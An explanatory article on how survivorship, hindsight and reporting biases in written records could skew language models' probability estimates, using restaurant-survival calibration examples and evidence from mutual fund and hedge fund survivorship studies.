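# How survivorship and hindsight biases in written records distort language model uncertainty

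## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, and people now ask them for probabilities as well as facts. Someone planning to open a restaurant, for example, might ask a model how likely it is to last five years. The model's training text contains many reviews, guidebook entries, anniversary features and owner interviews about restaurants that lasted. A restaurant that closed after eight months left a few reviews and perhaps a notice in the local paper. If the model's estimate reflects how much was written about each group of restaurants instead of how many restaurants were in each, it will be too high.

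The right answer is close to 50%. Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, followed 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in the western United States through government employment records from 1992 to 2011. The median life was about four and a half years, so slightly fewer than half reached five. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts five-year survival at 55.3% for accommodation and food services businesses that opened in March 2013, a group that also includes hotels.

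Restaurants look more durable on review sites. Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Can Consumer-Posted Photos Serve as a Leading Indicator of Restaurant Survival?*, studied 17,719 US restaurants listed on Yelp. About a quarter of them closed between 2004 and 2015, and the average age at the end of that period was about twenty years. These figures can't be read as a five-year survival rate, because the sample includes chains and many restaurants that opened long before Yelp existed. Still, anyone who learned about restaurants from those pages would read about roughly three survivors for every closure.

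Other writing biases estimates in the opposite direction. A 2003 television advertisement claimed that nine in ten restaurants fail in their first year, and the figure was widely repeated. Luo and Stark put the true figure at 17%. A model that repeated the advertisement's claim would greatly underestimate a restaurant's chance of surviving its first year. The direction of a model's error therefore has to be measured, because reasoning about restaurants can't establish it.

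Text records successes more often than failures and settled outcomes more often than open ones, and most accounts of past events were written by people who knew the outcome. Does that skew make language models' probabilities wrong, and if so, in which direction and by how much? Such errors could instead come from the further training that developers do after a model's initial training on text.

### Training on text, and what comes after

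The first stage of training produces a base model. A training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a passage up to some point. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If the passage runs "five years later the restaurant was still" and the next word is "open", a model that gave "open" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 gets 2.30. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection of text.

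This procedure does not check the text against the world. A restaurant that nobody wrote about adds no penalty, however typical it was.

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good replies, then adjust it using ratings from people who compare its answers, or rewards for answers that a program can check. Each of these steps can change its probabilities. If raters prefer encouraging replies, for instance, the model might become more optimistic about restaurants than its training text alone would make it. But post-training can also make a model less optimistic. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training made Alibaba's Qwen models less optimistic and Meta's Llama models more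 so.

### Three readings of a model's uncertainty

Researchers get at a model's uncertainty in three ways, and the results do not always agree.

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to look at the probabilities it gives to words. After "Will this restaurant still be open in five years? Answer:", a researcher with access to those probabilities can compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". For longer answers, the researcher has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that many wordings express one meaning. "Yes", "Probably" and "It should be" split the probability among them, so a low probability for any one of them may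 reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the restaurant.

Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask the same question many times and look at the spread of the answers. If 14 of 20 replies are "yes", the reading is 0.7. Researchers can group replies that mean the same thing before counting them. This method needs no access to the model's internals. For one-word answers sampled at the model's own probabilities, the share of "yes" approaches the probability the model assigns to that word. The two readings differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each run may reason differently.

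The easiest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it for a percentage. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that when a model produces an answer and a confidence score together, it may consider only the answer it already favours when setting the score. One remedy is to ask for probabilities for several candidate answers that must add up to one. The model also predicts a stated "70%" as text, so the number could in principle reflect habits in how people write percentages.

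Post-training affects these readings differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), drawing on work from 2023, reports that training on human ratings can worsen the calibration of word probabilities, and that the percentages a model states afterwards can be more reliable. A finding about word probabilities in a base model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about the percentage an assistant gives a would-be restaurant owner.

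### Calibration, worked through for ten restaurants

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. To check calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and plot each group's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. The resulting calibration curve lies on the diagonal when calibration is perfect.

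Two numbers summarize the results. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, with each group of forecasts weighted by its size.

Suppose a model forecasts whether ten new restaurants will last five years. It gives each of five promising ones an 80% chance and each of five doubtful ones a 40% chance. Three of the promising restaurants and one of the doubtful ones last. The survival rate is therefore 60% in the promising group, against a forecast of 80%, and 20% in the doubtful group, against a forecast of 40%. Both gaps are 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. For the Brier score, each promising restaurant that lasted adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04,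 and each that closed adds 0.64. The doubtful restaurant that lasted adds 0.36, and each that closed adds 0.16. The sum is 2.40, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.24.

Here is that forecaster beside three others who faced the same ten restaurants, of which 40% lasted:

| Forecaster | Promising five (3 lasted) | Doubtful five (1 lasted) | Average forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
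| Too hopeful | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Too extreme | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Same number for all | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated and discerning | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 |

The hopeful forecaster and the extreme one have identical scores but different problems. The hopeful forecaster has a directional bias, meaning that its probabilities for one kind of outcome are too high (or too low) on average. Its whole calibration curve lies below the diagonal, and subtracting 20 points from every forecast would correct it. The extreme forecaster is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to 0 or 100%. Its average is exactly right, but its calibration curve crosses the diagonal and is flatter than it. Pulling every forecast toward the middle would correct this. Subtracting 20 points would improve its forecasts for the promising restaurants but push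 those for the doubtful ones below zero.

A model can have both faults at once, but a single error score cannot distinguish them. Cho and Koshiyama criticize the standard measures on these grounds, since the same ECE is compatible with optimism, pessimism or neither. Many studies also lose the direction of the error by recording how confident a model is that its own answer is correct, which turns a 30% chance of "yes" into 70% confidence in "no". The wording of the question matters too. A model that leans toward success will overestimate the probability of "yes" for "Will it stay open?" and underestimate it for "Will it close?", whereas a model that leans toward "yes" will overestimate it for both.

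The forecaster who gave every restaurant a 40% chance of lasting was perfectly calibrated, because 40% is the base rate, the share of all restaurants that last. But the forecast gives no insight into any particular restaurant. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about a papal election. Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. If a forecaster instead gives five front-runners 10% each and one of them wins, the forecast is far more useful, even though it is worse calibrated.

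They also warn against comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. The forecaster gets a lower, and therefore better, score on the second set without having any more skill.

Ten forecasts are enough to show how to calculate calibration, but far too few to judge whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five unrelated restaurants an 80% chance of lasting, three or fewer will last about a quarter of the time, just by chance.

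### Missing cases, altered accounts, unequal coverage, leaked answers

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from drawing conclusions from cases that lasted or succeeded when the others are missing from the record. In the Second World War, the US military was inclined to add protection where returning aircraft had the most hits. The statistician Abraham Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over the planes, so he inferred that the parts with few holes were those where a hit brought a plane down. Casselman found in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that this account rests on a recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, and that most other details of the popular story are plausible reconstruction.

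Closed restaurants are missing from the record, like the planes that did not return, and so are failed funds, which drop out of tables of fund returns. The same gap can appear in the tests researchers write for models. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down early in 2025. Journalists write less about it afterwards, so a researcher who builds forecasting questions from the news will probably never ask about its revenue later that year, which would be zero. When failures are missing in this way, we should expect a bias toward success.

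Hindsight bias leaves a case in the record but changes the account of it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as judging an event, once its outcome is known, to have been more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Their example is a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the election and, after he won, remembers giving him at least 80%. Psychologists measure the effect by comparing a person's estimates before and after the event. Another method, which Baruch Fischhoff used in 1975, is to tell only some participants the outcome and ask everyone to judge as if they did not know it.

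Roese and Vohs argue that later knowledge helps with the next decision but is a bad standard for judging what someone could have known earlier. Retrospective text, meaning an account written after the outcome was known, makes this mistake easy. An article about a failed restaurant will mention its poor location and high rent, but plenty of restaurants survived with both, and nobody wrote those facts up as warning signs. A model trained on such articles might treat weak clues as strong ones, which would make it overconfident about success in some cases and about failure in others.

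Reporting bias is the gap between how often things are written about and how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Each account of a race may be accurate, but losing is written about less. Survivorship bias is in effect the extreme case, where coverage falls to nothing. Unequal coverage does not always favour success, because people write about what is surprising or matters to them, and sometimes that is a failure. In the same text, "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by about fifteen to one.

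Look-ahead bias is a testing fault that inflates a model's results when researchers ask about past events whose outcomes were in its training text. A model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing, and it may answer questions about anything earlier from memory instead of judgment. Paleka and colleagues, who call the problem temporal leakage, caution that published cutoffs are approximate. They also show that a question can reveal its answer even to a model that has no memory of the outcome. In 2021 one could sensibly ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who gets that question in 2025, and knows that the examiner already has the answer, can deduce "no", because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

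Leaked answers make a model look more accurate than it is, so they can hide the distortion that the other three biases cause. Researchers have two main ways to avoid this. They can ask the model about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, then wait for the results. Or they can build a time-locked model, trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date, and ask it about later events.

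## Theory: what training on text calibrates a model to

Imagine that a base model's training text contains 100 passages that begin "five years later the restaurant was" and continue with either "open" or "gone". In 75 of them the next word is "open", roughly the proportion of survivors that Zhang and Luo found on Yelp. If the model gives "open" a probability q and "gone" the remainder, its average penalty over these passages is

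−0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.65 at q = 0.9. It reaches its minimum of 0.56 at q = 0.75, which is the share of passages that continue with "open". For any other split, too, the penalty is lowest when q equals that share. The formula does not include the share of restaurants that last five years, which is about half, so a model that answered 0.5 on that basis would get a higher penalty than one that answered 0.75.

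A proper loss is a penalty that is lowest when predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, which here are the frequencies in the text. Real training only gets near the minimum, so it isn't obvious that real models are calibrated even to the text. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed that a model is nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment to its finished predictions would reduce the loss by much, even if it isn't the best possible predictor. They also proved the converse.

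Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the argument for language models. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probabilities of those texts by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is still one. Near s = 1, the loss changes at a rate of

(share of the model's output that falls in A) − (share of the training distribution that falls in A).

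If the model produces such texts 40% of the time and people write them 30% of the time, making them slightly less likely will lower the loss. Further training should make that change, which pushes the difference towards zero. This is a weak form of calibration because it covers only one threshold, but both of the percentages it compares are shares of text.

### Calibration to language, and false statements from true text

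In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) also define calibration relative to text. A model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a fraction z of naturally occurring language. By this standard, a model that generates restaurant success stories exactly as often as people write them is calibrated, however many restaurants fail.

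Their theorem is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. One of their examples is a sentence about what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. Nobody can deduce such a fact from other facts, so a model either saw it in training or has to guess. Suppose half of the facts of this kind in the training text appear there exactly once. By a classic statistical estimate, about half of the facts in a fresh sample of text would then be new. A model calibrated to the text has to leave roughly that much probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In general:

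hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

The proof assumes a world that does not change, documents sampled independently, at most one such fact per document and no prompts. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, if true, equally likely to appear in text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the second half of that assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

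Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no false statements, and this assumption matters more for survivorship. They treat errors copied from the training text as a separate problem, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". But every sentence in a collection of restaurant stories can be true even if most of the stories are about restaurants that survived. Fact-checking would not change that proportion, and a model could be perfectly calibrated to the collection.

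### From words to meanings

A base model spreads its probability over many wordings of one answer, so a model that is calibrated on tokens isn't necessarily calibrated on answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether answers are calibrated too. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, then checked how often that answer was correct. They ran more than 650 experiments on four families of models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

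Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all of these experiments, and small models did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation, only the first step of which they fully prove. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answers on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Finally, they argue that the adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it produces the first word.

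That last condition leads to a testable prediction. A model that works through a problem in writing can't predict its answer before it has done the work, so its calibration may break down. This happened on the mathematics problems, where base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the replies. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on ratings or rewards, because that training does not minimize prediction loss. In a comparison of three related models, the base model and a version trained on example replies were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between replies.

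These results are good evidence that base models can turn word prediction into sensible confidence about answers. They are much weaker evidence about restaurants, because on trivia questions what people write mostly matches what is true. Experiments on such questions therefore can't show whether a model is calibrated to the text or to the world. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only where the test questions resemble the training text, and they name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where it may fail.

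Their measure can also miss a directional bias, because it is based only on the answer the model favours. In a hypothetical case, a model gives half of the restaurants an 80% chance of lasting, and 70% of them last. It gives the other half a 20% chance, and 10% last. The model is always 80% confident in its favoured answer, which is right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, or 80% overall. By this measure the model is perfectly calibrated, even though all its survival forecasts are ten points too high.

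### Survivorship multiplies the odds

The rates below are hypothetical round numbers. They illustrate how far unequal coverage would shift a model's probabilities if the model learned the frequencies of text.

Suppose a fraction p of restaurants last five years. Writers produce on average s1 passages about each restaurant that lasted and s0 about each one that closed. Out of N restaurants, the survivors account for pN × s1 passages and the closures for (1 − p)N × s0. A model that learns the share of passages about survivors therefore learns

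q = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0).

The result is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Dividing q by 1 − q gives

q / (1 − q) = (s1 / s0) × p / (1 − p).

Unequal coverage multiplies the true odds of survival by the ratio of the coverage rates for survivors and failures. If each survivor gets five times the coverage of each failure, a true chance of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 36% (odds of 5 to 9).

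| True chance of lasting | Learned if survivors get five times the coverage | Learned if closures get five times the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 2% |
| 25% | 63% | 6% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 75% | 94% | 38% |
| 90% | 98% | 64% |

A ratio of five is plausible. In Gordon and Van Durme's web text, "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race".

The bias is directional: every probability in the middle column is too high, so the whole calibration curve lies below the diagonal. The error is largest, at 38 points, when the true chance is 31%, and it shrinks towards both ends. For likely successes, the bias could be mistaken for overconfidence, since 90% becomes 98%. But an overconfident model would push a 10% chance towards zero, whereas this one raises it to 36%.

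Two papers make versions of this argument for particular fields. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the population of firms as a mixture of survivors and failures, each weighted by its share. If the text omits the failures, a model learns only about the survivors, and crashes and bankruptcies look rarer than they are. In the terms used above, s0 is zero and q is 100% whatever p is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on papers with positive results would learn that most experiments succeed, and might misjudge which research directions are viable. Both papers, like the derivation here, argue from the make-up of the text, so they give a reason to expect the bias in models but do not measure it.

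### Hindsight makes useless clues look informative

Hindsight bias can distort a model even when writers cover every restaurant equally. For example, knowing that the owner works every shift doesn't help predict whether a new restaurant will survive, because nearly all owners do, including those whose restaurants close. The numbers are again hypothetical.

Suppose that of 100 restaurants, 60 last and 40 close, and each gets one article, written after the outcome is known. Journalists looking for an explanation mention the hard-working owner in 90% of the articles about survivors and 30% of those about closures. That makes 54 mentions among survivors and 12 among closures, so 82% of the articles that mention hard work are about restaurants that lasted. A would-be owner then tells a model that she will work every shift. If the model treats her remark like a mention in an article, it will give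 her restaurant an 82% chance of lasting, although the right answer is still 60%.

Mentions of high rent might bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose high rent also makes no difference to survival, but journalists mention it in 30% of articles about survivors and 90% of those about closures. Then 18 articles about survivors and 36 about closures mention it, and a model that estimates survival from these counts will give a restaurant with high rent a 33% chance of surviving.

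The model is overconfident, because 60% of restaurants last whether it gives them an 82% or a 33% chance. Its calibration curve is flat and crosses the diagonal. If the two groups are the same size, its average forecast is 58%, close to the truth, but its Brier score is 0.30. That is worse than the 0.24 it would get by forecasting 60% every time, and even the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

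The error grows with the amount of detail. Each mention of a flattering clue triples the odds, so two unrelated clues raise the forecast from 60% to 93%, and three raise it to 98%. A user who describes a plan carefully could get a more extreme answer than one who gives only the basics, even though none of the extra details matter.

When both distortions operate, their effects on the odds multiply. If survivors get five times the coverage, the 82% forecast rises to 96% and the 33% forecast to 71%. Unequal coverage raises both forecasts, and hindsight accounts for the gap between them. But the two effects can be clearly distinguished only if the test questions contain a fair mix of favorable and unfavorable clues. Would-be owners tend to describe their strengths, so questions they wrote would contain mostly favorable clues, and hindsight alone would make a model too optimistic on average.

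### How a model might avoid these errors

Both derivations treat the training text as one pool, but a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text in the passage. Anniversary features, business plans and government tables look different, so a model can learn a different frequency for each. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to this case, and expect a model trained on a mixture of several kinds of text to be calibrated on each kind separately, provided it can predict its own answers and distinguish the kinds. Similarly, a model that can use dates to distinguish articles written before an outcome from those written after it could, in principle, discount the explanations in the later ones.

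There are two difficulties. First, an article written on a restaurant's opening night can't include whether the restaurant lasted, so a model learns from such articles what people expected. Second, a user's question has to resemble the right kind of text. "I'm opening a noodle bar, what are my chances?" is closer to an advice column than to a table of statistics. If the question resembles nothing in the training text, the theory does not predict that the model will be calibrated.

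A model can also use a base rate that someone has written down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 55.3% is available online, and a user can paste it into a question. The model may still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account in which the frequencies of the training text act as a starting assumption, and a frequent association can outweigh contrary evidence in the prompt. That account deals with a choice between two candidate answers, so it explains how a stated base rate could be outweighed but doesn't show how often this happens.

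Some evidence suggests that base models learn more than raw counts of phrases. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested models released between 2018 and 2023 on pairs of similar sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher", which describes an impossible event. They were less consistent in preferring "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny", which describes an unlikely but possible one. These models are old, and the study does not trace the weakness to reporting bias. But they did worse at judging how likely possible events are, which is the kind of judgement that survivorship and hindsight distort.

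The percentages that a model states are a separate matter. When the training text contains "there is a 90% chance", the penalty depends on whether the model predicted the "90", not on whether the event later happened. If writers who put 90% are right 75% of the time, a model that predicted their text perfectly would write 90% in the same situations and be just as overconfident.

Stated percentages can also differ from a model's other probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe experiments in which the prompt gives the probability that a biased coin lands heads, such as 0.7. Models repeat the figure correctly when asked, but they do not pick "heads" or "tails" with matching probabilities. Words such as "unlikely" raise a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) concludes that models learn the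 meaning of such words from how people use them in the training text. Models' readings still differ from people's in a consistent direction, especially for negatively worded expressions, whether or not the event is desirable. Even a model with perfect internal probabilities could therefore mislead a reader through its choice of words.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not cover the percentages a model states. The two derivations are likewise best read as predictions about a base model's word probabilities and its answers when asked repeatedly. Experiments are needed to determine whether an assistant's stated "80%" shows the same errors.

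### When selection can be undone

Whether a sufficiently clever reader of the same text could work out the true rates depends on how cases were selected for it. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows that the probability of an outcome, given what is known about a case, can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if selection does not depend on the outcome among cases with the same known facts. For example, suppose journalists write more about restaurants in big cities but, within each city, are equally likely to cover restaurants that survive and restaurants that close. A reader can then recover the correct survival rate for each city from their articles.

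If coverage depends on the outcome itself, more text doesn't correct the bias. Suppose half of all restaurants last and survivors get five times the coverage. About 83% of articles would then be about survivors, the same share as if 83% of restaurants lasted and all got equal coverage. No method can tell these two cases apart from the articles alone, so any correction needs an assumption or a fact from outside them. Wald, for example, had to assume that hits fell evenly over the bombers.

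If coverage depends only on the outcome, the odds ratio between groups is the same in the text as in reality. Suppose promising restaurants have a 50% chance of lasting and doubtful ones a 20% chance, which makes the odds of lasting four times as high for the promising group. If survivors get five times the coverage, the survival rates in the text are 83% and 56%, but the odds are still four times as high for the promising group. A model trained on this text could rank restaurants correctly and estimate correctly how much promise raises the odds, yet predict survival chances that are far too high for both groups.

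An outside base rate is then enough to correct the forecasts. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend selecting by outcome when events are rare. Their data on international conflict contain 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher could keep every war and an equal number of peaceful observations, and save most of the cost of collecting data. Wars would then make up half the sample, but a researcher who knows their true share can correct each forecast by dividing the odds of war by about 291. Similarly, someone who knows that half of the restaurants last, but sees 83% in the text, can divide the odds of lasting in each forecast by five.

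Outside data can also help when coverage depends on another feature correlated with survival. Suppose that, in the articles, 70% of chain restaurants last and 50% of independent ones do. If chains make up 75% of the restaurants in the articles but only 20% of all restaurants, the overall survival rate in the articles is 65%. If coverage is equal within each group, the two separate rates are correct, and a census that counts chains provides the right weights, which give an overall rate of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%.

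King and Zeng warn that their correction fails when selecting cases by outcome also introduces other differences. Hospital patients with liver cancer, for example, have all sought medical care, while a random sample of healthy people includes many who would not seek it. Hindsight bias also makes the correction fail, for a related reason. In the example of the hard-working owner, 60% of the articles were about survivors, which is the true rate, so correcting the base rate changes nothing and the clue still looks informative. To fix that error, a model would need accounts written before the outcome, or records of the owner's hours for every restaurant.

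Training text contains some of the outside information these corrections require, including government statistics, registers of closed companies and old forecasts with dates on them. A model could combine this information with the stories. But training optimizes the model to predict the stories as people wrote them, so it rewards a correction only where the text itself contains one.

Failures that left no trace are the hardest case. If no article mentions any restaurant that closed, a model could still use a base rate to give every new restaurant, say, a 50% chance of surviving. But it could not learn from the articles which restaurants have better or worse odds than that, because it would have no closures to compare with the survivors.

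## How much missing failures distort financial records

A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it, usually in shares and bonds. When a fund closes, its results often disappear from the tables that savers consult, but its name remains in old directories. Researchers can therefore list all the funds that existed at some date, find out what happened to each, and compare the survivors with the whole group. Few other fields let researchers measure so directly how missing failures affect a record.

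### Counting the dead funds

Fund companies usually get rid of a poorly performing fund by merging it into another, and less often by liquidating it. Either way, its track record disappears from the databases that fund companies and the media generally use (McDonald, *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2004). Morningstar's OnDisc, a commercial product, gave returns back to January 1976, but only for funds that were still operating when the disc came out. Anyone who used it to calculate the average fund's return for 1976 would have left out every fund that had since failed.

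To avoid this, *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) follows 188 US share funds, each with at least $15 million, from the end of 1976, whether or not they survived. By the end of 1993, 42 of them had merged into other funds, and the paper uses the terms of each merger to calculate what investors received. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001), by the same researchers, repeats the main results. After an adjustment for risk, the surviving funds trailed the market by 0.13% a year and the merged funds by 2.88%.

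Weighting those two figures by the number of funds gives an average of −0.74% for the whole group, so a database of only the surviving funds would make the average fund look about 0.6 percentage points a year better than it was. Elton and colleagues' own estimates range from 0.4 to 1 point, depending on the length of the period. A bias of this size is enough to make funds that on average lost to the market seem to have roughly matched it.

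*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002), the largest of these studies, covers all known diversified US share funds from 1962 to 1995. Of 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, at an average rate of 3.6% a year. Those funds had underperformed the survivors by about four percentage points a year. Carhart and colleagues then assembled every possible survivors-only sample from these data. Samples covering one year overstated the average annual return by 0.07 points, those covering five years by 0.37, and those covering ten by 0.66. Beyond fifteen years the error levelled off at about one point.

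The error grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. If a sample contains only funds that were still open at the end of 1995, a fund that did badly that year is probably in it, because its owners hadn't given up on it yet. A fund that did badly in 1985 and 1986 had plenty of time to close, so the returns for those years come from a more heavily selected group. Carhart and colleagues prove that if funds closed after a single bad year, the error would be the same for samples of any length.

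Rebuilding a full record is difficult because failed funds' returns may be missing even when the funds are listed. The University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices sold a database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title, and Elton and colleagues checked it against their own sample. The database listed the dead funds but had no monthly returns for many of the small ones. Of 51 small funds without monthly returns, 50 had merged, liquidated or met an unknown fate. A researcher who used only funds with monthly data would have overstated average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year, about 40% of the ordinary survivorship bias.

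### Survival can look like skill

Missing failures can also create false patterns. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) responded to evidence that funds with good past results went on to have good future ones. It showed that leaving out failed funds could, by itself, produce evidence that strong.

Suppose 100 cautious funds return 0% each year, while each of 100 bold funds gains or loses 20% with equal probability, whatever it did the year before. No manager has any skill, and any fund that loses 20% closes. About 50 bold funds remain after the first year and about 25 after the second. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will find that every fund that gained 20% in the first year did so again in the second. About half of the first-year winners lost 20% in the second year, but those funds are no longer in the data.

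In real mutual funds, however, Carhart and colleagues found that good and bad performance persisted less among survivors than in the full sample. Funds usually close after several poor years, so a survivors-only sample loses those that did badly twice in a row and keeps those that did badly once and recovered. Because funds that recovered are overrepresented, past results look less informative than they are. In both studies, missing failures distort the apparent value of a clue, but the direction of the distortion depends on the rule that determines which cases drop out.

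### Hedge funds choose when to appear

Hedge funds are private investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, and US law does not require them to publish their returns. Many report to commercial databases anyway, mainly to attract investors. A manager can run a new fund for two years without reporting its returns, then start reporting only if the results are good. The database then adds the earlier returns too, while unsuccessful trial runs never appear. The resulting distortion is called backfill bias.

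*The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) reviews estimates of backfill bias. In 2005, Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha found that backfilled returns were 7.3 points a year higher than returns reported after a fund had joined the database. Backfilling raises the average return by that gap multiplied by the share of months that are backfilled, so if a fifth of the months were backfilled, the average would rise by about 1.5 points. William Fung and David Hsieh had estimated the bias at 1.4 points in 2000.

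Researchers often try to remove backfilled returns by deleting each fund's first 12 or 24 months. Jorion and Schwarz show that this mostly fails, because the backfill varies so much in length. About 60% of funds had more than 12 months of it and 40% had more than 24, so deleting 12 months cut the proportion of backfilled returns by only 18%, and deleting 24 months cut it by 28%. The remaining backfill was enough to make small, young funds look better than large, old ones, since funds are small and young during the period that gets backfilled. The reliable remedy is to discard all returns from before the date the fund joined the database, but many databases don't record that date.

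Managers can also stop reporting before the worst losses. *Survivorship Bias Explained* (2016), on the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. A hedge-fund index included the fund's gains but not its final losses.

A financial record with large gaps can still have an average that is nearly right. *Inferring Reporting Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2009) used the US shareholdings that large institutions must disclose to the government every quarter to identify 1,199 hedge fund companies and estimate their returns. Companies that reported to a database did about as well as those that did not. Performance fell after funds began reporting, and it also fell after they stopped. The unreported periods therefore include strong returns from before funds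 joined and weak ones from after they left, and the two roughly cancel out. The filings cover only larger companies and only their shareholdings, so the result may not hold for hedge funds in general.

### From funds to whole markets

Some whole stock markets have also failed, closing because of war, revolution or expropriation. Investors who want to know what shares return over the long run usually look at the US record, which is long and unbroken.

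*Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) models a market's price as a random walk (a series of unpredictable steps) with an upward trend and a floor. A market that touches the floor closes and drops out of history. Markets that never touch it have higher average returns than the process that generated them, and the higher the floor, the larger the difference. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) explains that surviving markets also seem to recover reliably from their falls, because a market that kept falling would not be in the sample. Goetzmann mentions British shares, which plunged in the early 1970s and then recovered. Buying at the bottom was a good bet in retrospect, but he writes that "we will never know" whether recovery was ever certain.

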